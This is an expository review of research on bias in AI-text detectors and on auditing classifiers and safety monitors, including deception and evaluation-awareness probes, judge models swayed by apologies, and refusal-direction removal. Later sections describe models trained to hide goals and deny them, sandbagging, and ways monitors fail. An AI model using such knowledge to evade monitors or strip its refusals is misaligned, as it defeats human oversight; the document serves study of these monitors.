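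Language models tend to choose likely tokens, so their text usually has low perplexity. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a cutoff. Others use perplexity as one feature among several. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained detectors on the perplexity of the whole essay and its spread across sentences. He calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an old model, because most of the newer models he studied don't give users the necessary probabilities. Some detectors compare the probabilities from two language models. Others are classifiers trained on labelled human and AI texts, which may or may not learn something like perplexity.

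A perplexity cutoff that works for one kind of writing can fail for another. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that in Czech, typical perplexity was about 27 for published human texts, mostly journalism, and 8.5 for GPT-4o's imitations of them. A cutoff of 15 would separate these two sets fairly well. But typical perplexity was only about 11 for human-written Wikipedia articles and 10 for thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, so the same cutoff would flag a typical student's abstract.

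### Ninety-one TOEFL essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers. Its essays in the study dated from 2020 or earlier, so people almost certainly wrote them.

On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

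The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. Liang and colleagues suggested, as "one possible explanation", that non-native writers use a narrower range of words and so produce text with lower perplexity. Other accounts state this more firmly. In Optics & Photonics News' *AI Detectors Show Bias Against Nonnative English Speakers*, James Zou, a co-author of the study, says that text using common English words gets a low perplexity score and is likely to be flagged. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, says that many detectors work by measuring how predictable text is, and that this is why they flag multilingual students.

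The explanation depends on two claims, that writing in a second language lowers perplexity and that low perplexity leads detectors to flag text. The 18 essays support the second claim, and the comparison is useful because they all came from the same forum. For the first claim, Liang and colleagues analysed 1,574 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from authors in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), but this doesn't show whether detectors would flag them.

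The two sets of essays also differed in other ways that could affect the flags:

- **Age and task:** TOEFL candidates practise a standard exam format, while the Americans were about 13 or 14 and answered school prompts.
- **Selection:** people may post their better or corrected essays on a forum. The American essays came from a dataset for automated grading, which needs weak essays as well as strong ones.
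- **Errors:** children may misspell more words than prepared exam candidates, which would raise their perplexity.
- **Length:** the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, according to Turnitin, a company that sells a detector.
- **First language:** the writers probably shared one, so the result may not hold for speakers of Arabic or Spanish.

### Rewriting by ChatGPT

To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and to simplify those in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

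| Essays | Flagged as written | Flagged after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, with "native" word choices | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American, with simplified word choices | 5.2% | 56.7% |

Perplexity rose in the first set and fell in the second, as the explanation predicts. But this kind of paired rewrite changes the correct answer as well as the wording, because ChatGPT has now written part of every essay. A detector that flags a simplified American essay may be right. The rise from 5.2% to 56.7% therefore mixes the effects of simpler words and real AI authorship.

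The TOEFL result is stronger evidence because flags fell even though AI involvement rose, so the change in authorship can't explain the drop. Something about the wording must have changed the scores, but it's less clear what, since ChatGPT may also have corrected grammar or restructured sentences.

More literary wording also lowered detection when no second-language writer was involved. The detectors flagged up to 100% of admissions essays that ChatGPT had written from scratch, but at most 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in more literary language. So the drop in flagged TOEFL essays shows that such wording can help a text evade these detectors, whether a person or ChatGPT wrote it, but it doesn't show that plain wording caused the original gap.

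A good negative control would have been to have ChatGPT reword both sets of essays while keeping the vocabulary at the same level. If this alone had raised the flag rate for American essays to 40%, most of the observed rise would not have been due to simpler words.

The experiment might also turn out differently with current detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. GPTZero was one of the seven detectors in the 2023 study. A student who now asks a chatbot to polish an essay to avoid a false accusation could make a flag more likely.

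### Turnitin and short texts

Turnitin's detector was not among the seven. According to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), the company first responded that its training data included writing by multilingual students, so its tool shouldn't have this bias. Turnitin based this claim on how it had built the tool and had not yet published any measurements.

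In October 2023, Turnitin scientist Adamson compared the detector's false positive rates for English learners and native speakers in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. He tested up to 2,000 texts from each group at each of two lengths, short (150–300 words) and long (at least 300). Among long texts, the difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant, and both rates were slightly above the company's 1% target. Among short texts, the difference was larger and both rates were well above the target. Turnitin had already raised its minimum length from 150 to 300 words that May (THE Journal, *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*, 2023).

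For long texts, this is reasonable evidence against a gap in Turnitin's product anywhere near as large as the one in 2023. It is weaker evidence against a small gap, because a test with 2,000 texts per group would detect a difference between false positive rates of 1.0% and 1.5% less than a third of the time. Turnitin was also testing its own product.

The results don't establish that short length caused the gap in the TOEFL study. If both groups' essays were short, their length would make both sets harder to classify. Length could explain the gap only if the TOEFL essays were shorter than the American ones, or if shortness causes more errors for learners than for native speakers. Adamson's results suggest that shortness does affect learners more, but his short and long texts were different essays, often written for different tasks. Cutting the long essays to 200 words and running the detector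 again would have tested the effect of length by itself.

A later study shows that short essays don't have to cause many false positives if the detector is trained on similar writing. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) used essays of at least 100 words that people had written in ten minutes for an English proficiency test. A classifier trained on human and GPT-3.5 essays from the same test flagged only 4 of 1,000 new human essays. The study had no native-speaker group, but most people who take such a test are presumably learners.

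### The GRE, with custom detectors

The 2023 comparison confounded the writers' first language with the task. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) instead compared people who had taken the same exam, the GRE, which ETS runs for graduate school admissions. According to Zu and colleagues, the researchers trained detectors on 10,000 human essays and 10,000 ChatGPT essays for 50 GRE writing tasks, using features that included GPT-2 perplexity and measures from ETS's automated grading software. The best detector was almost 100% accurate on essays it hadn't seen in training, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

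This shows that a detector can use perplexity without penalising second-language writers. The other features may have compensated for learners' low perplexity. Grading software of this kind counts grammatical errors, and a detector could learn that errors suggest a human writer.

The study can't show whether the 2023 detectors were biased, because Jiang and her colleagues tested only their own detectors. When a detector makes almost no mistakes, its error rates can differ only slightly between groups of writers. ETS had thousands of real answers to each kind of task, while a commercial detector has to handle essays on any subject, from any course.

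*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) also kept the task the same, using essays by 2,496 learners and 73 native speakers on the same two questions. After regression adjustment, the Binoculars detector was 94.8% accurate for people learning English as a foreign language and 89.8% accurate for native speakers. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 result, though they appear to reverse it. For each human essay, the dataset contained 12 AI-written ones meant to imitate that writer, so the accuracy mostly reflects how many AI texts Binoculars caught. It could be higher for learners even if the detector flagged a larger share of their real essays.

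### Non-native writing in Czech

Al Ali and colleagues tested both steps in the explanation in Czech. To test the first, they used a small Llama model to compare the perplexity of 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with that of 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. They also measured the perplexity of the English essays from the 2023 study with the same model.

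| Essays | Typical perplexity, non-native | Typical perplexity, native |
|---|---|---|
| English (2023 study) | 12 | 20 |
| Czech | 32 | 24 |

The English result held up with a newer model, but the Czech result was the opposite. Al Ali and colleagues' explanation is that a limited vocabulary lowers perplexity, while spelling and grammar errors raise it. Czech words have many different endings, so learners make more errors, and these raise perplexity more than the limited vocabulary lowers it.

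Perplexity also fell as the learners improved, to about 19 for a group of just 29 proficient writers. This could help explain a result in *The impact of falsely detecting AI-generated text on academic assessment* (Waked, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2024), which ran detectors on handwritten exams from an introductory university writing course. Essays with higher grades drew more false flags. If limited language were the whole cause, weaker essays should have drawn more.

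For the second link, Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector. A simple word-counting detector flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that chance could explain. A neural network called RobeCzech seemed much more biased until the researchers looked at the text files.

| RobeCzech | Non-native flagged | Native flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 47.6% | 28.4% |
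| With non-breaking spaces replaced | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Retrained with random noise added | 32.6% | 37.7% |

Of the datasets in the study, only the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that keeps two words on the same line. Replacing them with ordinary spaces turned a 19-point gap against non-native writers into a 10-point gap in their favour. The character is unrelated to how well someone writes Czech, so an auditor who compared only the flag rates would have reported a serious bias against learners.

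The third detector, a commercial service called Plagramme, flagged 2 of 100 essays by non-native writers and 1 of 100 by native writers. With so few essays, the true gap could be about four points, but not the 56 points of the 2023 study. Across all the detectors, scores correlated only weakly with perplexity among texts of the same origin (at most 0.2 in absolute value).

Plagramme also handles English, so the researchers ran it on the essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, yet its scores had almost no correlation with the essays' perplexity. The gap therefore remains in a more recent detector, but low perplexity doesn't seem to be the reason for it.

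The Czech study's native writers were schoolchildren, as in the 2023 study, so age may have affected the comparison. RobeCzech also performed poorly, flagging more than a quarter of the human essays in both groups, so its results offer little evidence about products that people use.

### Professional editing as a natural experiment

A natural experiment uses a change that happened for reasons unrelated to the research. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, dating from 2018 to 2025, from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. The dataset includes each document before and after a native speaker edited it. As in other paired rewrites, the author and content stay the same within each pair, but here a person did the rewriting instead of ChatGPT.

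Jeong works for Wordvice, which supplied the data. The company lets its editors use AI to check grammar but not to rewrite text, and the study relies on the editors having followed this rule.

The table covers the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. Detectors under "token statistics" use simple measures of how likely each token is, while those under "probability patterns" use more elaborate measures, such as comparing two models. The last column is on a scale from 0 to 1.

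| Detector | Kind | Originals flagged | Change in flags after editing (points) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 0.0 | +0.001 |
| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | +0.1 | +0.017 |
| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.8% | 0.0 | +0.012 |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.6% | 0.0 | +0.006 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 92.7% | +1.8 | +0.018 |
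| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | −5.6 | −0.044 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability patterns | 24.7% | +5.4 | +0.038 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | −13.0 | −0.130 |
| LastDE+ | Probability patterns | 19.5% | +6.9 | +0.031 |
| DiVeye | Probability patterns | 2.1% | −1.2 | +0.013 |
| BiScope | Probability patterns | 1.9% | −0.6 | −0.021 |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Probability patterns | 0.1% | 0.0 | +0.003 |
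| Binoculars | Probability patterns | 0.1% | 0.0 | +0.003 |

False positive rates therefore ranged from practically 0% to 100% on the same human documents. Much of this range comes from the cutoffs. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a score between 0 and 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, this meant flagging any text with a perplexity below about 148. Typical perplexity was 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones, so this cutoff would flag nearly any readable English. Li and Wan reproduce figures from another benchmark in which GLTR's false positive rate falls from 99.3% to 0.05% as the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

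The rates near zero are also hard to interpret without miss rates, which the study couldn't measure because it included no AI-written texts.

The score changes after editing are more informative. The same edits lowered the scores of three detectors and raised those of the other ten. For most detectors, the change was larger in more heavily edited documents. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes. By the researchers' standard, the changes were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

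Editing by a native speaker slightly raised the scores of all four detectors that use token statistics. If native-sounding English had higher perplexity, the scores should have fallen. The two effects in the Czech study can reconcile this result with the ChatGPT experiment. Wordvice's editors mainly corrected and clarified the text and hardly changed the variety of its vocabulary, so they probably made it more predictable. ChatGPT had instructions to change the word choices, which made the text less predictable. Making English sound more native can therefore raise or lower its perplexity, depending on what the editor changes.

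The results for MAGE and RADAR are harder to explain by predictability. Both are classifiers trained on examples, and both became more likely to label a document as human after editing. Park and colleagues suggest that such detectors respond to higher-level patterns from their training data, but did not test this.

The paper also reports conflicting numbers for the same period. It gives RADAR's false positive rate as 75.8% in one place and 88.3% in another, and it reports both that DiVeye flagged fewer documents after editing and that it flagged slightly more. Park and colleagues also state that the change in flags doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff. That can't be right, because a detector that already flags 99.8% of the originals has almost no room to flag more, however much its scores rise.

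The most lightly edited documents are another reason to doubt that editing caused the changes in score. If it had, their scores should have changed least, but Binoculars' average score rose by 0.028 in the most lightly edited fifth and fell by only 0.002–0.004 in the others. Something besides the edits may have differed between the two versions of each document, such as the way the service saved the files. The researchers had 5,916 documents that the editor left unchanged, whose scores would make a good negative control.

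Editing had much less effect on documents from 2023 to 2025. It reduced MAGE's flags by 3.1 points, down from 13.0. Park and colleagues attribute this to more polished writing in general. Authors may have used ChatGPT before submitting their manuscripts, which would leave less for an editor to correct. If so, some of the "human" originals from those years were partly AI-written.

The study shows that style affects scores when the author and content stay the same. It included no documents by native speakers, so it can't show whether any of the 13 detectors treats non-native writers worse.

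### Likely-autistic writers on Reddit

Autistic students and academics have also reported being falsely accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether a detector is more likely to flag writing by autistic people. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, at most one per user, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2.

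The detector flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the general ones. Length could have explained the difference, because the likely-autistic posts were shorter on average and the detector flagged shorter posts more often. The researchers kept only posts of more than 300 words, cut each to exactly 300, and ran the detector again. This time it flagged 1.7% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.2% of the general ones.

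Differences in length therefore don't explain this gap. Neither does perplexity, which was about the same in both groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the likely-autistic posts. In a regression that adjusted for perplexity, word length, sentence length and variation in sentence length, the likely-autistic posts still had 50% higher odds of being flagged.

A difference in topic is the main explanation left to rule out. People in autism forums write about diagnosis, therapy and sensory problems, and the researchers did not match the posts by topic. They could test this by comparing what the same people write in other forums. The group labels are also uncertain, because some people in the autism forums aren't autistic and some in the general forums are. If the labeling errors are random, they would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. Some posts may also be AI-written, which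 would affect the gap if one group used AI more.

The detector's low rates here also cast doubt on a figure in the Wordvice study. The detector listed there as RoBERTa is a version of the same OpenAI model, and it flagged 92.7% of the manuscripts at the same cutoff of 0.5. On the benchmark that Li and Wan cite, it flagged 6.6% of human texts. Academic manuscripts may differ that much from other writing, but swapping the model's "human" and "AI" outputs would also turn a rate of about 7% into about 93%. If that happened, editing would have made the manuscripts look more human to this detector, not less.

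### One set of essays, several answers

Detectors give different results even on the original 91 TOEFL essays. The seven detectors tested in 2023 flagged 61.2% on average, and Plagramme later flagged 23.1%. Pangram reports that its detector flags none of them, and only 0.032% of 25,021 learner texts in total. The company was testing its own product, though it says it kept these texts out of the training data. Even with no flags among 91 essays, the true flag rate for essays like these could be about 3%.

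The essays are the same in each case, so nothing they have in common, including their writers' first language, is enough to cause a flag. The result also depends on the detector. Still, the gap remains. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which 16 detection systems labelled learners' essays as AI-written more often. It also cites an audit of four detectors in which open systems misclassified up to 78% of human texts as AI-written. When the auditors allowed at most 0.5% false positives, only one commercial detector could still detect AI text.

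Low perplexity probably contributes to false positives in some detectors, especially those that calculate it directly. It doesn't explain Plagramme's errors on the TOEFL essays, the gap on Reddit or the effect of editing on MAGE. No other single mechanism accounts for all of these results either.

A university therefore can't infer from the 2023 study, or from Turnitin's reply to it, how its detector performs on its own students' writing. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* describes a case in which the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales partly upheld a student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

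## Can looking inside a classifier or monitor show what it responds to?

In paired rewrites and adjusted comparisons, an auditor changes or sorts the messages and counts the flags without looking inside the classifier. An auditor with access to the model can also examine how it processes a message before flagging it. Feature attribution divides a score among the words of a message, and activation probes use the numbers a language model computes internally.

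### Scoring each word

The simplest attribution method hides one word and measures how far the score falls. If a message scores 0.80 and drops to 0.30 when "Muslim" is hidden, the word contributes 0.50. But a word's contribution depends on the surrounding words, since "black" means something different next to an insult than next to "coffee".

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used a method that averages over the context:

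φ(p) = average of [s(x) − s(x without p)]

Here s(x) is the model's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". The average covers many versions of the message in which a language model has replaced the words near p. The result estimates how much p contributes to s(x), regardless of the words around it.

The researchers trained a classifier on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. "Jews", "islam" and "muslim" were among the 20 words that pushed its scores furthest towards "hate". To test for false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing at least one of 25 identity terms and assumed all were harmless. The classifier flagged 22.2% of them as hate speech.

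They then retrained the classifier with a penalty of α times the sum of φ(w)² over the identity terms, which pushes each term's own contribution towards zero. For comparison, they trained a classifier on posts with the terms deleted.

| Training | News articles flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught | Gab flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Identity terms deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
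| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 69.4% | 64.3% |

The strong penalty cut false positives on news as much as deleting the terms did, without making the classifier miss more hate. But it made the flags on Gab less accurate. These results are averages of ten training runs whose scores varied by several points, so the small differences mean little.

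The researchers already had good reason to suspect identity terms, and they chose the 25 terms by reading the top words of a simpler classifier. But the ranking also contained words that nobody would have put on such a list. Before the penalty, the top 20 included "nitrous" and "niro", perhaps because they start with the same letters as a racial slur. After the penalty, it included "stayed" and "ought". Attribution can therefore reveal words that nobody suspected, but someone has to notice that they don't belong there.

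### Planted signals

With a real classifier, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell whether attribution found it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by adding a known spurious signal to the training data. They trained image models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and gave the training images of one category a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

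Attribution methods for images produce a map of the pixels that matter to the model's output. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, maps from faulty models scored 0.65–0.81, depending on the method, so attribution did find the tag. But maps from sound models scored 0.46–0.61 on the same images. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

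The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People not warned about spurious signals gave the faulty model a median of 3 if they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 if they saw none. Among those warned, only people with a concept-based explanation, which measures reliance on a concept the user names, gave it a median as low as 2. Those with highlighted maps gave the faulty model 3 and the sound one 4, but their ratings of the faulty model did not differ significantly from those of people with no explanation.

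*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. Adebayo's team studied only images, but they cite a similar experiment on text in which success depended on the task and the kind of signal.

For a text classifier, attribution is most useful when the auditor already suspects a word. The auditor can run attribution on messages that contain the word, then swap the word and check whether the score changes. Attribution is much less useful for features that have no location in the text, such as length, formality or the style of a translation. Highlighting words also wouldn't have revealed the invisible spaces that distorted RobeCzech's results on Czech essays.

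### A probe that learns the format

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on another model's internal states. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A typical probe takes the list h from one layer and computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The language model computes h anyway, so a probe costs very little to run, which makes it attractive as a monitor.

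Training will use anything in h that separates the two sets of examples. Suppose every deceptive example is a role-play and every honest one is a plain answer to a question. The probe can then learn to recognise role-play. These invented flag rates show what such a probe would do with all four combinations:

| | Role-play | Question-answering |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95% | 10% |
| Honest | 90% | 5% |

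A test built like the training data would include only deceptive role-play and honest question-answering. On that test, the probe would catch 95% of deception with 5% false positives. Adding honest role-play and deceptive question-answering shows that changing the format moves the flag rate by 85 percentage points, while deception moves it by only 5.

A simple check is to see whether a much cruder method does as well on the same test. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to probes that detect malicious requests and found that basic methods using short sequences of words performed comparably. That result alone shows only that the test is too easy to reveal whether a probe recognises harm. Further experiments, including some on datasets with the harmful meaning removed, indicated that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

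### Recognising a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect this "evaluation awareness", usually by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary user requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated prompt format from context in Llama 3.1 8B. She matched the two sets of training prompts by length and had another model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The table shows how often the probes classified each kind of prompt as a test.

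| Prompts | Ordinary training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The ordinary probe clearly responded to the benchmark layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without that layout, had almost no effect. Devbunova trained the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that a prompt's format no longer predicted its label.

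*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the paired probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. But the "test" and "real use" prompts came from different collections, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. It flagged all the opening lines of conversations as tests, though such lines give little sign of a test. It flagged none of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, which are test prompts. Training the probe on some collections and testing it on others would show whether it had learned anything more general.

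*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task, once as a request for help and once as part of a test, with style, length and topic matched. The paper argues that this matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. It controls for format, but the probe could still respond to words such as "benchmark" rather than to the model's recognition of a test.

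### Lies, personas and instructions

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes on harmless falsehoods. The probes flagged 87–100% of responses when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line, but fewer than 36% when it translated or paraphrased a lie from a story. The recited, translated and paraphrased lies came from the same collection, so falsehood alone can't explain the difference. Acting might explain it, but the translations and paraphrases also included honest explanatory sentences, which would lower a score averaged over the whole response. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of responses and the other 4%.

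von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a more controlled test. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from characters such as a conspiracy theorist who denies the Moon landing. In this first version, each false answer followed a character prompt and each true one followed the default prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second version, both answers followed the same character prompt.

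Another test checked whether the probe tracked truth or obedience to instructions. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, as more truthful than "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the false answer as more truthful.

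| What the probe's training contrasted | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

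The first two probes relied heavily on the prompt. The next two still worked when the prompt was the same, but they ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. The last is the researchers' own probe. They designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its result on the characters is better evidence than its perfect score on obedience. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

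The two studies also define lying differently. Gupta's team labelled a medieval peasant's false beliefs honest because the character isn't trying to deceive anyone. Von Klinski's team labelled a medieval physician's false beliefs lies because they contradict what the assistant says by default. The definition determines whether a probe's result on such characters is an error, so an auditor has to choose one before counting errors.

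*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a negative control in which probes trained to tell honest from deceptive instructions still separated the two when the inserted response made no claim that could be true or false. The probes were therefore detecting the instruction rather than a lie.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) interprets the same sensitivity more favourably. It found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance and the training data 2.5%, and concluded that probes capture an intent to deceive. But a probe that only responded to the wording of an order to lie would also depend heavily on the prompt. The negative control supports this simpler explanation, at least for the probes tested there.

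Evidence is mixed on whether detectors trained in one language work in others. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on English lies about capital cities in a small Qwen model. The probe detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0, even when the prompts had the same length. However, the facts were very simple, and if the order to lie was also translated, the probe could have responded to that order in each language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) studied hallucinations, which are false statements but not necessarily lies. It found that detectors trained only on English did significantly worse in other languages. Training on all five languages in the study brought performance close to that of detectors trained and tested in the same language.

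A change of dataset can matter even within one language. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for Qwen models were trained on one set of lies and tested on another. When set to catch 90% of lies, they flagged over 30% of truthful answers.

### The same denial from two models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) answers much of this criticism with a test in which the text doesn't reveal whether a denial is a lie. The test used versions of a Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two versions denied having the same goal, but only one had it, so the same denial was a lie from only one of them. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

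Format, topic and language can't explain that result, because they were the same on both sides. But the two versions had different weights, so their activations could differ for reasons unrelated to lying. In a second comparison, the researchers kept the weights the same and changed the topic by asking each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUC was 0.90 or higher for five of eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. Neither weights nor topic alone can explain both sets of results.

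The researchers had made the task easier by keeping only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't. They also argue that the probe was right in its worst result, on a model trained to underperform in maths, because that model may not have believed it had the goal. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but it also means that labelling a statement as a lie depends on judging what the model believes.

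Reading the activations may not have been necessary either. The researchers also tried comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. Across the eight versions, this method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### Judges and the text around an answer

Many of these experiments use a language model to label the answers, and such judges can respond to surface features too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one, and asked which was safer. The right response was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version 97 percentage points more often than the original. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

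In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the answers had an effect of up to 29 points. Larger judges agreed more with human annotators but were not consistently harder to sway. Agreement can be misleading because safe answers often contain apologies, so a judge that relies on apologies will often agree with people. A panel of three judges with opposing biases reduced the problem but did not remove it. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may not apply to current models.

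A user's prompt can influence how a guard model judges the answer. Tasawong and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify answers in their Southeast Asian benchmark with and without the prompt. When the prompt was harmful and the answer harmless, hiding the prompt reduced the share of cases in which the model flagged both from 4% to 1%. The harmful prompts had therefore caused the model to flag some harmless answers.

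But seeing the prompt also helped the model catch harmful answers. Among harmful answers to harmful prompts, the model flagged the prompt but passed the answer in 16% of cases, and hiding the prompt raised this to 26%. Tasawong's team call the prompt's influence a shortcut because the answers in their benchmark can usually be judged on their own. In ordinary use, though, an answer such as "yes, about 200 grams" can be impossible to judge without the question. A guard model that ignored prompts would avoid a few false positives but miss more harmful answers.

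### Erasing a feature

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about dialect or format, but not that the model uses it. To test that, an auditor can change the activations and see whether the flags change. The auditor first finds a direction v, of length 1, that represents the feature, for instance by averaging the difference in activations between dialect and standard versions of the same messages. The next step is to erase the feature from the activations h or add more of it:

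Erase: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Add: h′ = h + c·v

The number c sets how much to add. The model then completes its calculation from h′, and the auditor counts the flags. These results for a guard model are invented:

| Direction erased | Harmless dialect messages flagged | Harmless standard messages flagged | Harmful messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 8.0% | 80% |
| Dialect | 8.5% | 8.0% | 79% |
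| Random | 12.0% | 8.0% | 80% |

Erasing the dialect direction closes most of the gap between harmless messages and barely affects harm detection. The random direction, a negative control, shows that disturbing the model is not enough to produce the change. If harm detection had fallen to 50%, the dialect direction would also have carried information the guard model needs.

Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work on refusals as a good example of this kind of test. Researchers removed one direction from several open models, which then stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed near normal. The prediction that removing the direction would stop refusals could have failed, and the benchmark scores helped rule out general damage as the explanation.

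The examples used to find the direction limit what this test can establish. If the dialect messages also contain more slang, v will represent a mixture of dialect and slang, and the auditor can't tell by erasing it which of the two raised the scores. The auditor would need the same four versions of each message as in a good paired test, with slang and dialect varied separately.

A null result is also hard to interpret. The model may store the feature along several directions, so erasing one leaves the rest. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it, so a direction that fails to change the flags may still be useful for detection. A positive result can mislead if the change to the activations is large. Such a change can create activations that never occur in normal use, and the flags may then change because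 the model has stopped working properly.

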